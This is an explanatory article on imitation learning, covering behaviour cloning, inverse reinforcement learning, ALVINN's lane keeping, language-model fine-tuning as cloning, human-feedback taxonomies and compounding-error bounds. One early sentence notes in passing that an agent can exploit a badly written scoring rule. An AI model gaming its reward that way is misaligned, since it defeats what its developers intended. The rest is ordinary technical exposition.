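# Learning from human demonstrations and corrections that the agent's own policy did not produce

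## Policies, demonstrations and the two ways to learn from them

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent, such as a robot or a language model, learns a skill from examples that someone else produced. In reinforcement learning, a closely related approach, the agent tries things out and receives a numerical score for the result. According to Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a human can evaluate what the agent did in reinforcement learning, whereas in imitation learning the human shows how to do the task.

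A teacher can show an agent what to do in several ways. A demonstration is a run of the task that the teacher produces independently of the agent's attempts. A correction is a change the teacher makes to one of the agent's attempts. A goal example is a state, often an image, that shows the desired result but not how to reach it. In each case, at least some of the training data come from someone other than the agent, and this causes most of the subject's difficulties.

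*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for accepting the difficulties. People often find it easier to perform a task than to write a scoring rule for it, and an agent can exploit a badly written rule in ways nobody wanted. Trial and error can also be dangerous when the agent is a machine that works among people. The textbook recommends considering reinforcement learning instead when a good simulator makes trial and error easy, or when the expert performs badly or inconsistently.

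### A car that keeps its lane

Engineers fit a car with a camera behind the windscreen and a computer that can turn the steering wheel. A person drives the car for an hour while the computer records the camera picture and the position of the wheel several times a second. The engineers want a program that uses these recordings to keep the car in its lane without a driver.

The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, which consists of the facts that matter for what happens next, such as the car's position in the lane, its direction, its speed and the bend of the road ahead. The agent takes an action $a$, here a steering angle. The car moves, a new state follows, and the cycle repeats. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$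 is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. A single camera image does not contain the full state because it cannot show speed. Santana treats the image as the state for simplicity, but notes that the missing information may hurt performance and that adding recent frames can help.

A trajectory is the record of one run, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, and the horizon $T$ is its number of steps. At ten decisions a second, a five-minute drive has a horizon of 3,000. A reward is a number that rates a state and action, for instance 1 for each step inside the lane and 0 for each step outside it. Reinforcement learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The recordings of the human driver contain states and actions but no rewards.

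The last term is the state distribution, which is how often the agent is in each state when a given policy is in charge:

$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

For a careful human driver, nearly all of this probability lies close to the middle of the lane, while for a clumsy policy much of it lies near or past the lines. Driving differs from ordinary supervised learning, in which a program is trained on inputs paired with correct answers, because a steering program's mistake moves the car and so changes the next picture the program receives. A program that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting which photograph comes next.

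### On-policy and off-policy data

On-policy data come from running the policy being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, such as a human, a stronger model or an older version of the agent. Gammelli and colleagues call the policy in training the "target policy" and the policy that produced the data the "behaviour policy", and they list human demonstrators among the possible sources of off-policy data.

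Whether a recording is on-policy or off-policy depends on which policy learns from it, so the label can change while the recording stays the same. Suppose version 1 of the steering network drives for an hour and the engineers save the file. The file is on-policy data while they use it to update version 1. The update produces version 2, which steers a little differently, so the file is off-policy data if they use it again to improve version 2. The file would be off-policy from the start for another firm that trained its own network on it. The distinction is a matter of degree, since after a small update the two versions visit nearly the same states and the old file remains a fair sample of what the new version does.

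The recordings of the human driver are off-policy for every version of the network. They would be on-policy only for a learner whose policy was the driver's, such as the driver herself reviewing them to improve her steering.

Gammelli and colleagues describe on-policy methods as generally simpler and more reliable. Off-policy methods need extra mechanisms and can be less stable and slower to converge, but they can learn from data from almost any source. A basic on-policy method needs fresh experience after each update, which can require hours of driving when the agent learns on the road.

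### Copying the actions

There are two main routes from demonstrations to behaviour. Behaviour cloning is the more direct: supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each demonstrated state. The engineers cut the recorded trajectories into separate pairs of state and action, discard the order, and treat each pair as a question with its answer. Santana defines the training objective for a general measure of disagreement between the policy's output and the expert's action. With the usual choice for a policy that outputs probabilities, it becomes

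$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E,\; a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $d_E$ is the expert's state distribution, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the network. The term in brackets is a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the action the human took. The penalty is about 0.1 at probability 0.9, about 0.7 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. Nobody knows $d_E$ or $\pi_E$ exactly, so engineers average the penalty over the recorded pairs and adjust $\theta$ in small steps that reduce the average. For a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, a common model is a bell curve of fixed width centered on the network's predicted angle. The penalty is then the squared difference between that angle and the human's, apart from constants.

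The subscript $s \sim d_E$ means that the average runs over the states that the demonstrator visited. The human was almost never a metre from the middle of the lane, so the network can choose badly wrong actions there with almost no effect on its score. Once the network drives, however, the states come from its own distribution $d_{\pi_\theta}$. This mismatch is called covariate shift, and it means that one small error can lead to unfamiliar states, where the network makes further errors.

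### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Engineers ran into this problem in one of the earliest applications of neural networks to driving. Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) calls it the first end-to-end neural network to learn lane following from data. "End-to-end" means that one network mapped sensor input to steering, with no hand-designed detectors for road edges or lines.

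In *ALVINN*, a paper for the 1988 NIPS conference, Pomerleau trained the first version of the network without human demonstrations. He used 1,200 artificial pictures that showed the road from many positions and angles, and for each one he computed the correct answer, the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau also proposed training the network on real pictures while a human drove, but he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre after a mistake.

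Pomerleau (1991), in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, carried out the plan. He gave up the artificial pictures because they took about six hours of computing time to generate and did not match real roads well enough. For example, a network trained on artificial roads that curved less than the test road had trouble at a sharp bend. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* credits ALVINN with showing that a network trained in simulation could work on a real road, but Pomerleau later reported that the differences between artificial and real images often led to poor driving.

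In the new scheme, a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera picture and steering direction. The network now had only 960 inputs and five hidden units. This is behaviour cloning, and Pomerleau identified two faults in its plain form. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the data contained no examples of recovery from a misaligned position. Long straight stretches also filled the data with nearly identical pictures, and training on them could erase what the network had learned about bends.

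Pomerleau generated the missing recoveries with software that shifted each camera picture sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the perspective to look like the view from a displaced van. The human had given no steering directions for these fourteen pictures, so Pomerleau calculated them. He explained the calculation in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, where he used random shifts and small rotations instead of fixed steps. It assumed that the displaced van should head for the same point, a fixed distance ahead, that the person had been aiming for.

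To deal with the monotony, he kept a store of 200 pictures. Each new picture and its fourteen variants replaced fifteen old ones. In the 1991 version, ten of those fifteen were the pictures on which the network made the smallest errors. The other five were chosen at random, so that pictures from moments when the human briefly steered wrong would not accumulate. About fifty rounds took five minutes. Afterwards the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separately trained networks handled a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

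Neither paper gives results for a network trained without the shifted pictures, so the claim that they contributed to the success rests on Pomerleau's reasoning, not on a measured comparison. The reasoning is strong for this task because the shifts widened the training states to 1.75 metres on either side of the driver's path, and both the picture from a displaced camera and a sensible way back could be calculated with geometry. Few tasks allow either calculation. The shifts also did not help with differences other than displacement. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in that direction, but in the opposite direction, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from side to side because it had come to rely on the ditch more than on the road.

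Later projects got some of the variety from hardware. For the system described in *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017), three front-mounted cameras recorded ordinary driving on public roads, although the finished network steered using only one.

### Inferring the aim

The other way is inverse reinforcement learning. The learner infers a reward under which the demonstrations are good choices, then searches for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. Most algorithms alternate between these two steps until neither the reward estimate nor the policy changes much.

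Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a certain junction, but it has no guidance at a junction the expert never used. A learner that infers the reward may find that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and it can look for such roads anywhere in the city. A learner can also use an inferred reward when its body differs from the teacher's. A lorry that copied a small car's steering would cut across corners, but the aim of staying between the lines applies to both vehicles.

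In the lane-keeping example, inferring the driver's reward could solve the problem that Pomerleau solved with shifted pictures. A reward that falls with distance from the middle of the lane is still defined a metre away from it, so the car can work out the way back without ever having seen one. But the demonstrations do not single out that reward, because many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. On a straight road, a driver who stays in the middle might value equal distance from both lines, distance from the kerb, or a steady wheel. These rewards all fit the recordings but favour different actions after a skid. Any method that infers a reward therefore needs an additional principle for choosing among the candidates. It also has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for the reward it has inferred, which cloning does not require.

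### Language models as policies

The same vocabulary applies to a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the correspondence. The state is the prompt together with all the tokens so far, and the action is choosing the next token from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000. The transition appends the chosen token, so it involves no chance. The policy is the model's output, a probability for every possible next token given the text so far. The horizon is the length of the response. Rewards are often sparse, and *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that a single score for the finished text often outweighs all earlier rewards.

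Supervised fine-tuning is a stage of training in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes its loss as

$$L^{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s_t, a_t^*) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid s_t)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of responses and $a_t^*$ is the token that actually came next. This is the behaviour-cloning loss with text in place of roads. The states are again the demonstrator's. When the model trains on the fiftieth token of a response, the forty-nine before it are the writer's, while in use they are its own. The same paper contrasts this with the policy gradient, a basic method of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes the text itself and training raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than average for their state.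 Supervised fine-tuning thus uses off-policy data, and the policy gradient in this form uses on-policy data.

An action can also be larger than a token. A model that works as an agent may write a line of reasoning and then issue a tool call, an instruction to another program such as a search engine, and it is often convenient to count the whole step as one action. The loss keeps its form because the log probability of a step is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The transition changes because the next state now includes the search engine's reply, which the model does not control. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) trains a model in this way to manage its own working text, with another language model as the demonstrator. The developers first discarded the demonstrator's runs that failed or handled the text badly. At each remaining step, the training target was the demonstrator's thought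 and action, and the loss covered only the tokens of that step.

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates graphical interfaces and is a close counterpart of ALVINN. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and it is trained to produce a response that contains the action to execute. The developers trained it on data from common and unusual tasks, and on corrected actions collected by a process that starts from errors, so that it would learn to recover after something went wrong on the screen.

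## How behaviour a human produces differs from behaviour the agent produces

Observed behaviour is behaviour of the agent that a human watches and then judges, such as a drive in the lane-keeping car that a passenger scores seven out of ten. Generated behaviour is behaviour, or a desired outcome, that a human produces for the agent to learn from, such as the hour of human steering that the engineers recorded.

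Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) drew this distinction in *RLHF-Blender* when they designed software for collecting several kinds of human feedback. They noted that a program can store observed and human-generated behaviour in the same format. But they recommended treating human-generated behaviour differently, because it does not come from the policy that produced the observed behaviour.

Ratings and demonstrations are easy to sort this way, but corrections are harder because they contain both the agent's behaviour and the human's. Researchers have classified corrections in two ways.

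### Two taxonomies of feedback

After a survey of 141 papers, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, described human feedback along nine dimensions. One of them, target actuality, concerns the target of the feedback, meaning the states, actions or sequences that the feedback is about. An observed target comes from the agent's rollouts, which are runs with the agent's policy in charge. A hypothetical target can be any trajectory in the set $\Xi$ of all possible trajectories, or any feature of a state or action:

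$$\text{observed: } \xi \sim \pi, \qquad \text{hypothetical: } \xi \in \Xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, written $\tau$ above. Observed targets are sampled from the agent's behaviour, while hypothetical targets need not be, although some may look just like it. Metz and colleagues classify ratings, comparisons, action advice and corrections as observed, and demonstrations and goals as hypothetical. For a language model, they count a human's correction of a passage the model wrote as observed feedback, and a human-written answer to the prompt as hypothetical.

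*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes feedback by whether the human watches the behaviour, produces it, or shares control with the agent, which the survey calls "co-generative" involvement. It places improvements to the agent's behaviour in the co-generative category and divides them by timing. The complete uncorrected run is available if the human waits until the agent has finished. If the human intervenes while the agent is acting, for example by taking over, nobody sees how the run would have ended, and a learner can only estimate it.

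A corrected swerve is observed feedback in one taxonomy and co-generative in the other. Metz and colleagues classify corrections as observed, but they also note that the human has to imagine and supply a hypothetical sequence of actions. Each description is accurate for part of a correction, because the human observes the agent's attempt and then generates a replacement. For a learner that trains on the replacement, the label "observed" is misleading because it suggests that the training data come from the agent's own distribution.

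The taxonomies also differ on how many behaviours a correction is about. Metz and colleagues call it relative feedback because it compares the replacement with the attempt. Kaufmann and colleagues normally count only the attempt, but they accept that a learner can treat the correction as a comparison between the two. The choice matters in practice because a learner that only copies the replacement discards the information that the attempt was worse.

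### Four questions to ask about the data

We can describe the differences more precisely than a single label does by asking who chose the states, who chose the actions, what the human knew and could do, and whether the human was performing the task or teaching it.

Because earlier actions shape later states, the question about states asks whose actions led there. For a pair of state and action, the probability of appearing in the data is the product of the state distribution and the policy that chose the action:

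- in the agent's own run, $d_{\pi_\theta}(s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$;
- in a demonstration, $d_E(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)$;
- in action relabelling, where an expert names the right action for each state the agent reached, $d_{\pi_\theta}(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)$.

Relabelling keeps the agent's states and replaces only its actions. The opposite combination, $d_E(s)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, arises when a person drives and the agent only records the actions it would have taken. The behaviour-cloning loss also evaluates a network's actions in states that the person reached.

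A human can also influence the data by choosing when to comment. In the 2024 taxonomy, Metz and colleagues distinguish feedback that the system requests from feedback that people volunteer. Designers know the distribution of what requested feedback is about, but the human determines that distribution when volunteering feedback. For example, a passenger who speaks up only when frightened provides data mostly about frightening moments.

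A recording of a person's behaviour may not show what the person knew or why they acted. A driver might slow down because she heard a siren that the camera could not record. A driving instructor might exaggerate a turn so that a pupil notices it, but would not do so when driving home. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extreme case of teaching, the feature trace, in which a person demonstrates behaviour that steadily increases or decreases one quantity, such as the distance to a sensitive object. The person does this to explain what the quantity means, so a robot that copied the trajectory would be treating an explanation as an example of how to act.

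| Feedback | Whose actions led to the states? | Who chose the actions? | What must the human know or be able to do? | Performing or teaching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Agent's | Agent | Recognise good behaviour and use a steady scale | Teaching |
| Comparison | Agent's | Agent | Tell which of two runs is better | Teaching |
| Demonstration | Human's, after the start | Human | Do the task with the available controls | Either |
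| Action relabelling | Agent's | Human, without carrying them out | Know the right action in an unfamiliar situation | Teaching |
| Takeover | Agent's at first, then the human's | Agent before, human during | Notice trouble and recover in time | Either or both |
| Edit | Agent's up to the change, mixed after it | Agent, except where the human changed something | Find the fault and produce something better | Either |
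| Goal example | Usually unknown | Not recorded | Recognise or create the wanted result | Usually teaching |

### Formal definitions

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, give formal definitions of demonstrations and corrections. Their demonstration is a trajectory from an expert policy $\pi_e$, the policy that maximises the human's true reward:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{demo}}(\Xi) = \bar{\xi}, \qquad \bar{\xi} \sim \pi_e.$$

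The input is the whole space $\Xi$ because the demonstrator does not respond to any particular attempt. A correction takes a given segment of the agent's behaviour, $H$ steps long and starting at time $t$, and returns a change that makes it better:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{corr}}(\xi_{t:t+H}) = \Delta\xi_{t:t+H}, \qquad \xi_{t:t+H} + \Delta\xi_{t:t+H} \succ \xi_{t:t+H}.$$

An arbitrary change to a segment could produce an impossible trajectory, since changing the steering angle at one moment also changes where the car will be later. Metz and colleagues avoid this by allowing only changes that equal the difference between the segment and some other trajectory in $\Xi$.

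A reward $r$ that explains a demonstration $\xi_d$ must rate it at least as high as every alternative, so $r(\xi_d) \geq r(\xi)$ for every $\xi$ in $\Xi$. To explain a correction, $r$ only has to satisfy $r(\xi + \Delta\xi) \geq r(\xi)$. If the car is heading for a position 1.2 metres from the middle of the lane and the passenger brings it to 0.4 metres, the correction is valid, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a demonstration of ideal driving.

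The same run can serve as a demonstration or a correction. Metz and colleagues generated simulated feedback for an experiment on six feedback types. For each of the learner's segments, they reset the simulator to the segment's starting state and let trained expert models act from there. If the best expert run received more reward than the learner's segment, they stored it by itself as a demonstration and together with the learner's segment as a correction.

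These demonstrations do not fully satisfy the definition, because each one started from a state the learner had reached and was added to the data only if it beat the learner's attempt. Human demonstrations can also depend on the agent's attempts, and the degree of dependence varies. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study in which participants gave demonstrations with no context, after watching the robot act on its current estimate of the reward, or after an explanation based on features of the task. Someone who has just watched the robot fail may well demonstrate the part it got wrong. The human still produces a complete run, but its purpose is close to that of a correction.

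### Hard cases

A long takeover starts as a correction and can end as a demonstration. Suppose the agent lets the car drift towards the kerb, and the passenger takes the wheel and drives for a minute. At ten decisions a second, the takeover has 600 steps. If the car is back in the middle of the lane after three seconds, about 30 steps show how to recover from the agent's mistake. The other 570 are demonstration data for behaviour cloning, because the passenger is driving through states she would have reached on an ordinary drive.

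Inferring preferences from a takeover, however, still depends on what the agent would have done. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) divide an intervention into what the robot had already done, the rest of its plan, and the human's correction, which begins in the state where the human stepped in. They assume that the human preferred the correction to the rest of the plan, but not that the correction was the human's ideal. They can make this comparison because the robot had a plan. A steering network that picks one angle at a time has no such plan, so a learner would have to estimate what the network would have done. If the human takes control before the agent has acted, the human's behaviour is a demonstration, unless the human was reacting to a plan.

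When a human edits a model's text, the response contains behaviour from both. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and a human replaces tokens 50 to 54 with five others. The first 49 tokens are the model's own, produced in states that it reached. The last 146 are also the model's, but it wrote them after the original passage and might have continued differently after the edited one, so they are not an on-policy sample for the text that now precedes them. If the model writes a new ending after the edit, that ending is on-policy, although the human helped to determine where it started. A human who rewrites all 200 tokens has produced something close to a demonstration, with the model's draft as a reference. The 2024 taxonomy's single category for corrections of model text covers all these cases.

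A demonstration may also be something the agent could well have produced. One short drive along a straight road may be equally plausible for the human and the network. The source still makes it generated behaviour, but the distribution shift can be negligible. Whether it is negligible depends on length. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probabilities of its start, its actions and the environment's responses, and only the action probabilities differ between two drivers on the same road:

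$$\frac{P(\xi \mid \pi_\theta)}{P(\xi \mid \pi_E)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A network can closely match a human on each action and still give the whole trajectory a much lower probability, because the small differences multiply. If the network gives each human action 99 per cent of the probability that the human gave it, a 30-second drive of 300 steps is about 5 per cent as likely under the network as under the human. A five-minute drive of 3,000 steps is less than one trillionth as likely.

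A stronger model's trace can replace a human demonstration under the formal definition, which only requires an expert policy. Human involvement is then a poor guide to whether the student produced the behaviour. A person who picks the best of three traces from the stronger model only watches and judges, but the student wrote none of the text. The demonstrator's knowledge also differs, since a stronger model may share some of the student's gaps and lack things a human would know. Whether the stronger model is teaching or performing depends on whether the developers asked it to explain the task or just complete it.

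Ratings of behaviour that a human watched the agent produce can still be off-policy if they come from an older version of the agent, because the current version may no longer visit the same states. The ratings can also go out of date, because people adapt their feedback to the policy they are watching, as Metz and colleagues note in the 2024 taxonomy. A drive that earned seven points when the car usually left the road might earn four once the car drives competently. A comparison between two old drives is less likely to go out of date because the human judged them against each other. In the 2025 experiment, the segments came from 20 saved stages of training, but the ratings were calculated from the simulator's reward and so could not drift in this way.

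Another borderline case is a correction that changes the scene. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) allows such corrections in addition to the usual pushes on the robot. For example, a person might move a laptop out of a robot arm's path instead of pushing the arm. This changes the states without supplying a better robot action, so a learner can infer something about what the person values but has no action to copy.

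### What generated behaviour offers and what it costs

Behaviour that a human produces can carry more information per item than a judgement. If a task has 1,000 possible runs from the same start, a comparison shows that one run is better than another, while a demonstration of the best run shows that it is better than the other 999. But if the learner assumes a demonstration is the best run and it is only the third-best, two of the 999 inferred comparisons are false. A correction shows only that one run is better than another, but it also supplies the better run, which the learner may not have had.

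Researchers expect a demonstration to carry more information than a comparison, so they use fewer demonstrations. *MAVRL* (2026), a study of learning from several feedback types, used one demonstration and 64 comparisons in its grid-world experiments, and 32 demonstrations and 256 comparisons in a lunar-landing task. These ratios are design choices and do not measure how many comparisons a demonstration is worth.

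Although a single demonstration carries more information than a single comparison, comparisons can reveal more in the end. According to propositions in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), comparisons leave strictly less doubt than demonstrations or corrections about rewards that are weighted sums of features. This is because comparisons can rank any two trajectories, whereas demonstrations and corrections only constrain trajectories that share a starting state. The definitions behind the propositions cover every possible demonstration or correction, so the result concerns the limit of each feedback type, not the value of the first few items.

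A second advantage is that a human can show behaviour that the agent never tries. If the car has run off the road at every sharp bend, ratings can only separate worse failures from better ones. One human drive shows that the bend is passable and how to steer through it. Metz and colleagues therefore expect generated feedback to guide exploration best while the agent's skill is low.

The main drawback is that the human has to be able to do the task. Metz and colleagues (2023) observed that this is sometimes infeasible in continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces. A person can see that a simulated walking robot has fallen, but can hardly set the force at every joint many times a second. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learners struggle to outperform their demonstrators and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. They rate watching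 as the least demanding form of involvement and shared control as intermediate. A common compromise is to start from demonstrations, even very poor ones, and refine the result with judgements of the agent's own behaviour.

Behaviour that humans generate is also likely to vary more. In the 2024 taxonomy, Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent type of feedback, followed by corrections and then demonstrations, where the human chooses from a vast space without a reference. They base this on the number of options, not on measurements. They suggest giving people an existing sequence to modify, which makes the work easier but may bias the result towards the agent's attempt. Which option is easier also depends on the task. In a 2015 study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Kaufmann and colleagues, people usually preferred to re-rank the system's proposals when there were many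 possible actions, and to make small improvements to a trajectory when the task was complex.

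## Why imitation errors grow when the agent leaves the demonstrated states

Because of covariate shift, a steering network that errs once in a thousand recorded pictures can do much worse on its own drives. One mistake leads to another, which researchers call compounding error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on the resulting loss that grows with the square of the horizon.

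### The quadratic bound

The argument assumes that the policy has a small probability of error on the expert's states and that each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, for instance 1 for a step outside the lane. It assumes nothing about the policy's behaviour after its first error, so the policy may receive the maximum penalty at every step from then on.

Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner would choose a different action in the state that the expert reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the $T$ steps. Until its first mistake, the learner has taken exactly the expert's actions, so it is still in states that the expert reaches. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From that step on, at most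 $T - t$ steps remain, and each can cost at most 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a policy, then

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_E) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t) \;\leq\; T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil.

Take an error rate of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ at every step and a drive of $T = 100$ steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second. The expected number of mistakes is 0.1. If each costs a single step, the car loses 0.1 steps on average. If the first mistake is never repaired, a step goes well only when no mistake has happened up to and including that step. The expected loss is then

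$$100 - \sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.999^t \approx 4.9 \text{ steps},$$

which is 49 times as much for the same score on the recorded data. The table extends the calculation to longer drives.

| Horizon | Steps lost if each mistake costs one step | Steps lost if the first mistake is never repaired | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
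| 3,000 | 3 | 2,051 | 9,000 |

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss from an unrepaired mistake. The growth slows on long drives because the car cannot lose more steps than the drive contains. At 3,000 steps, the bound is three times the length of the drive, so it gives no information.

### Recoverability

The size of the loss depends on recoverability, meaning how much of the damage from one wrong action an expert could undo. It is usually measured by $u$, the largest increase in expected total cost from taking one wrong action in any state and letting the expert act from then on. If the expert can undo any mistake within one step, $u$ is about 1. If a mistake can put the car in a river, $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left.

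Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, quote a bound from a 2011 paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that uses this number:

$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_E) \;\leq\; u\,T\,\varepsilon'.$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the states the learner itself reaches. The bound comes from considering a drive in which the learner steers for the first $t$ steps and the expert steers for the rest. Moving the handover one step later replaces one expert action with one learner action. This adds at most $u$ to the cost if the two actions differ, and nothing otherwise. After $T$ moves, the learner steers for the whole drive, so the total increase is at most $u$ times the expected number of mistakes on the learner's own drive.

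A low error on recorded data does not guarantee a low $\varepsilon'$. On a wide, empty road, an expert could correct any drift almost at once, so $u$ is small. But a cloned network trained without pictures from the edge of the road may fail to turn back, and it then loses 4.9 steps in the example above. On a narrow causeway, where the first mistake puts the car in the water, the loss is also 4.9 steps, but $u$ is nearly 100. On the wide road, labels for the states that the network reaches could reduce the loss to about 0.1, which is why algorithms such as DAgger collect such labels from an expert. On the causeway, labels for the states after a mistake would not help because the car cannot recover, so the loss can be reduced only by making fewer mistakes.

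### Errors that repeat themselves

The bounds treat all errors alike, but errors can be much more harmful when they feed back into the network's input. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a yellow light, where a human driver decides whether to brake or accelerate based on the light and on pedestrians. But in the recordings, the best predictor of the current action is usually the previous one, because a driver who is braking tends to keep braking. A network that receives its previous action as an input can learn to rely on it. If the network then brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, which makes it more likely to brake again.

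Suppose a driver switches between the two pedals once every ten seconds, or once in 100 decisions. On recordings of her driving, a network that always repeats the previous action matches her 99 per cent of the time. Its errors all fall at the moments that matter, when she switches pedals. Tests on held-out recordings show the same 1 per cent error, because the previous action in those recordings is still the human's. If the network controlled the car, the previous action would be its own, so it would keep its first action for the entire drive.

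In 2019, de Haan and colleagues attributed this failure to causal misidentification, in which the network relies on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. Spencer and colleagues attribute it to covariate shift. They argue that the learner in these experiments could observe everything that influenced the expert, so a sufficiently flexible network would have learned the right policy from unlimited data covering all situations. With limited data or a limited network, some error remains, and it concentrates on inputs whose distribution changes once the network is in control. Spencer and colleagues accept the causal explanation when the expert reacts to something hidden from the learner.

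### Counting demonstrations instead of errors

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given and does not specify how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied the number of demonstrations directly and reached a more favourable conclusion about cloning. According to the summary in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), a longer horizon may do no harm when cloning uses the logarithmic loss, the usual penalty for a policy that outputs probabilities.

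The result depends on realizability, which means that the network can represent the expert's policy. As a simplified case, suppose there are $N$ candidate steering rules, each of which picks one action in every state, and one of them is the expert's. The logarithmic loss is infinite for any rule that gives a demonstrated action zero probability, so only the rules that match every action in all $n$ demonstrations remain.

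Now consider a bad rule that differs from the expert at least once in a fraction $\delta$ of the expert's drives. It survives $n$ independent demonstrations with probability $(1-\delta)^n$, which is at most $e^{-n\delta}$. Adding up these probabilities for all candidates shows that, with probability at least 95 per cent, every surviving rule has

$$\delta \leq \frac{\ln(20N)}{n}.$$

Only drives with a disagreement add loss, and each adds at most $T$, so the expected loss is at most $T\ln(20N)/n$. With a million rules, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, this is about 1.7 steps. Doubling the horizon doubles this bound instead of quadrupling it, so the number of demonstrations needs to grow only linearly with the horizon to keep the loss fixed. If the total loss of a run has a fixed maximum regardless of its length, as when all that matters is whether the car arrives, the number of demonstrations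 does not need to grow with the horizon.

Both bounds are correct because the quadratic bound uses the fraction of wrong actions, while the newer analysis uses the fraction of drives with any wrong action. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one drive in ten contains a single mistake, or that one drive in a thousand is wrong at every step. The quadratic bound is 10 steps in both cases, but in the second case the true loss cannot exceed 0.1, because 999 drives in 1,000 are perfect. Successive pictures from one drive are too similar to count as independent examples, so a standard analysis guarantees only that the error rate per action falls in inverse proportion to the number of drives. The quadratic bound multiplies that rate by $T^2$, and counting whole drives avoids one of the factors of $T$.

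The linear growth also requires shared parameters, meaning that the network uses the same rule at every step. If the expert could follow a different rule at each of the $T$ steps, there would be $N^T$ combinations, and the logarithm would grow with $T$. The required number of demonstrations would then grow quadratically again, and in some problems of this kind, even a learner that can question the expert cannot avoid this growth.

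An expert who acts randomly is harder to copy. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left half of the time and on the right otherwise. Even a perfect copy of her policy will often disagree with a recorded action, so the learner cannot rule out a policy after one mismatch. It has to estimate the probability of each action, and the error in such estimates usually shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Halving the loss can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, and the number needed for a given loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Fewer extra demonstrations are needed when the random choices hardly affect the outcome, as when both sides of the obstacle are equally safe.

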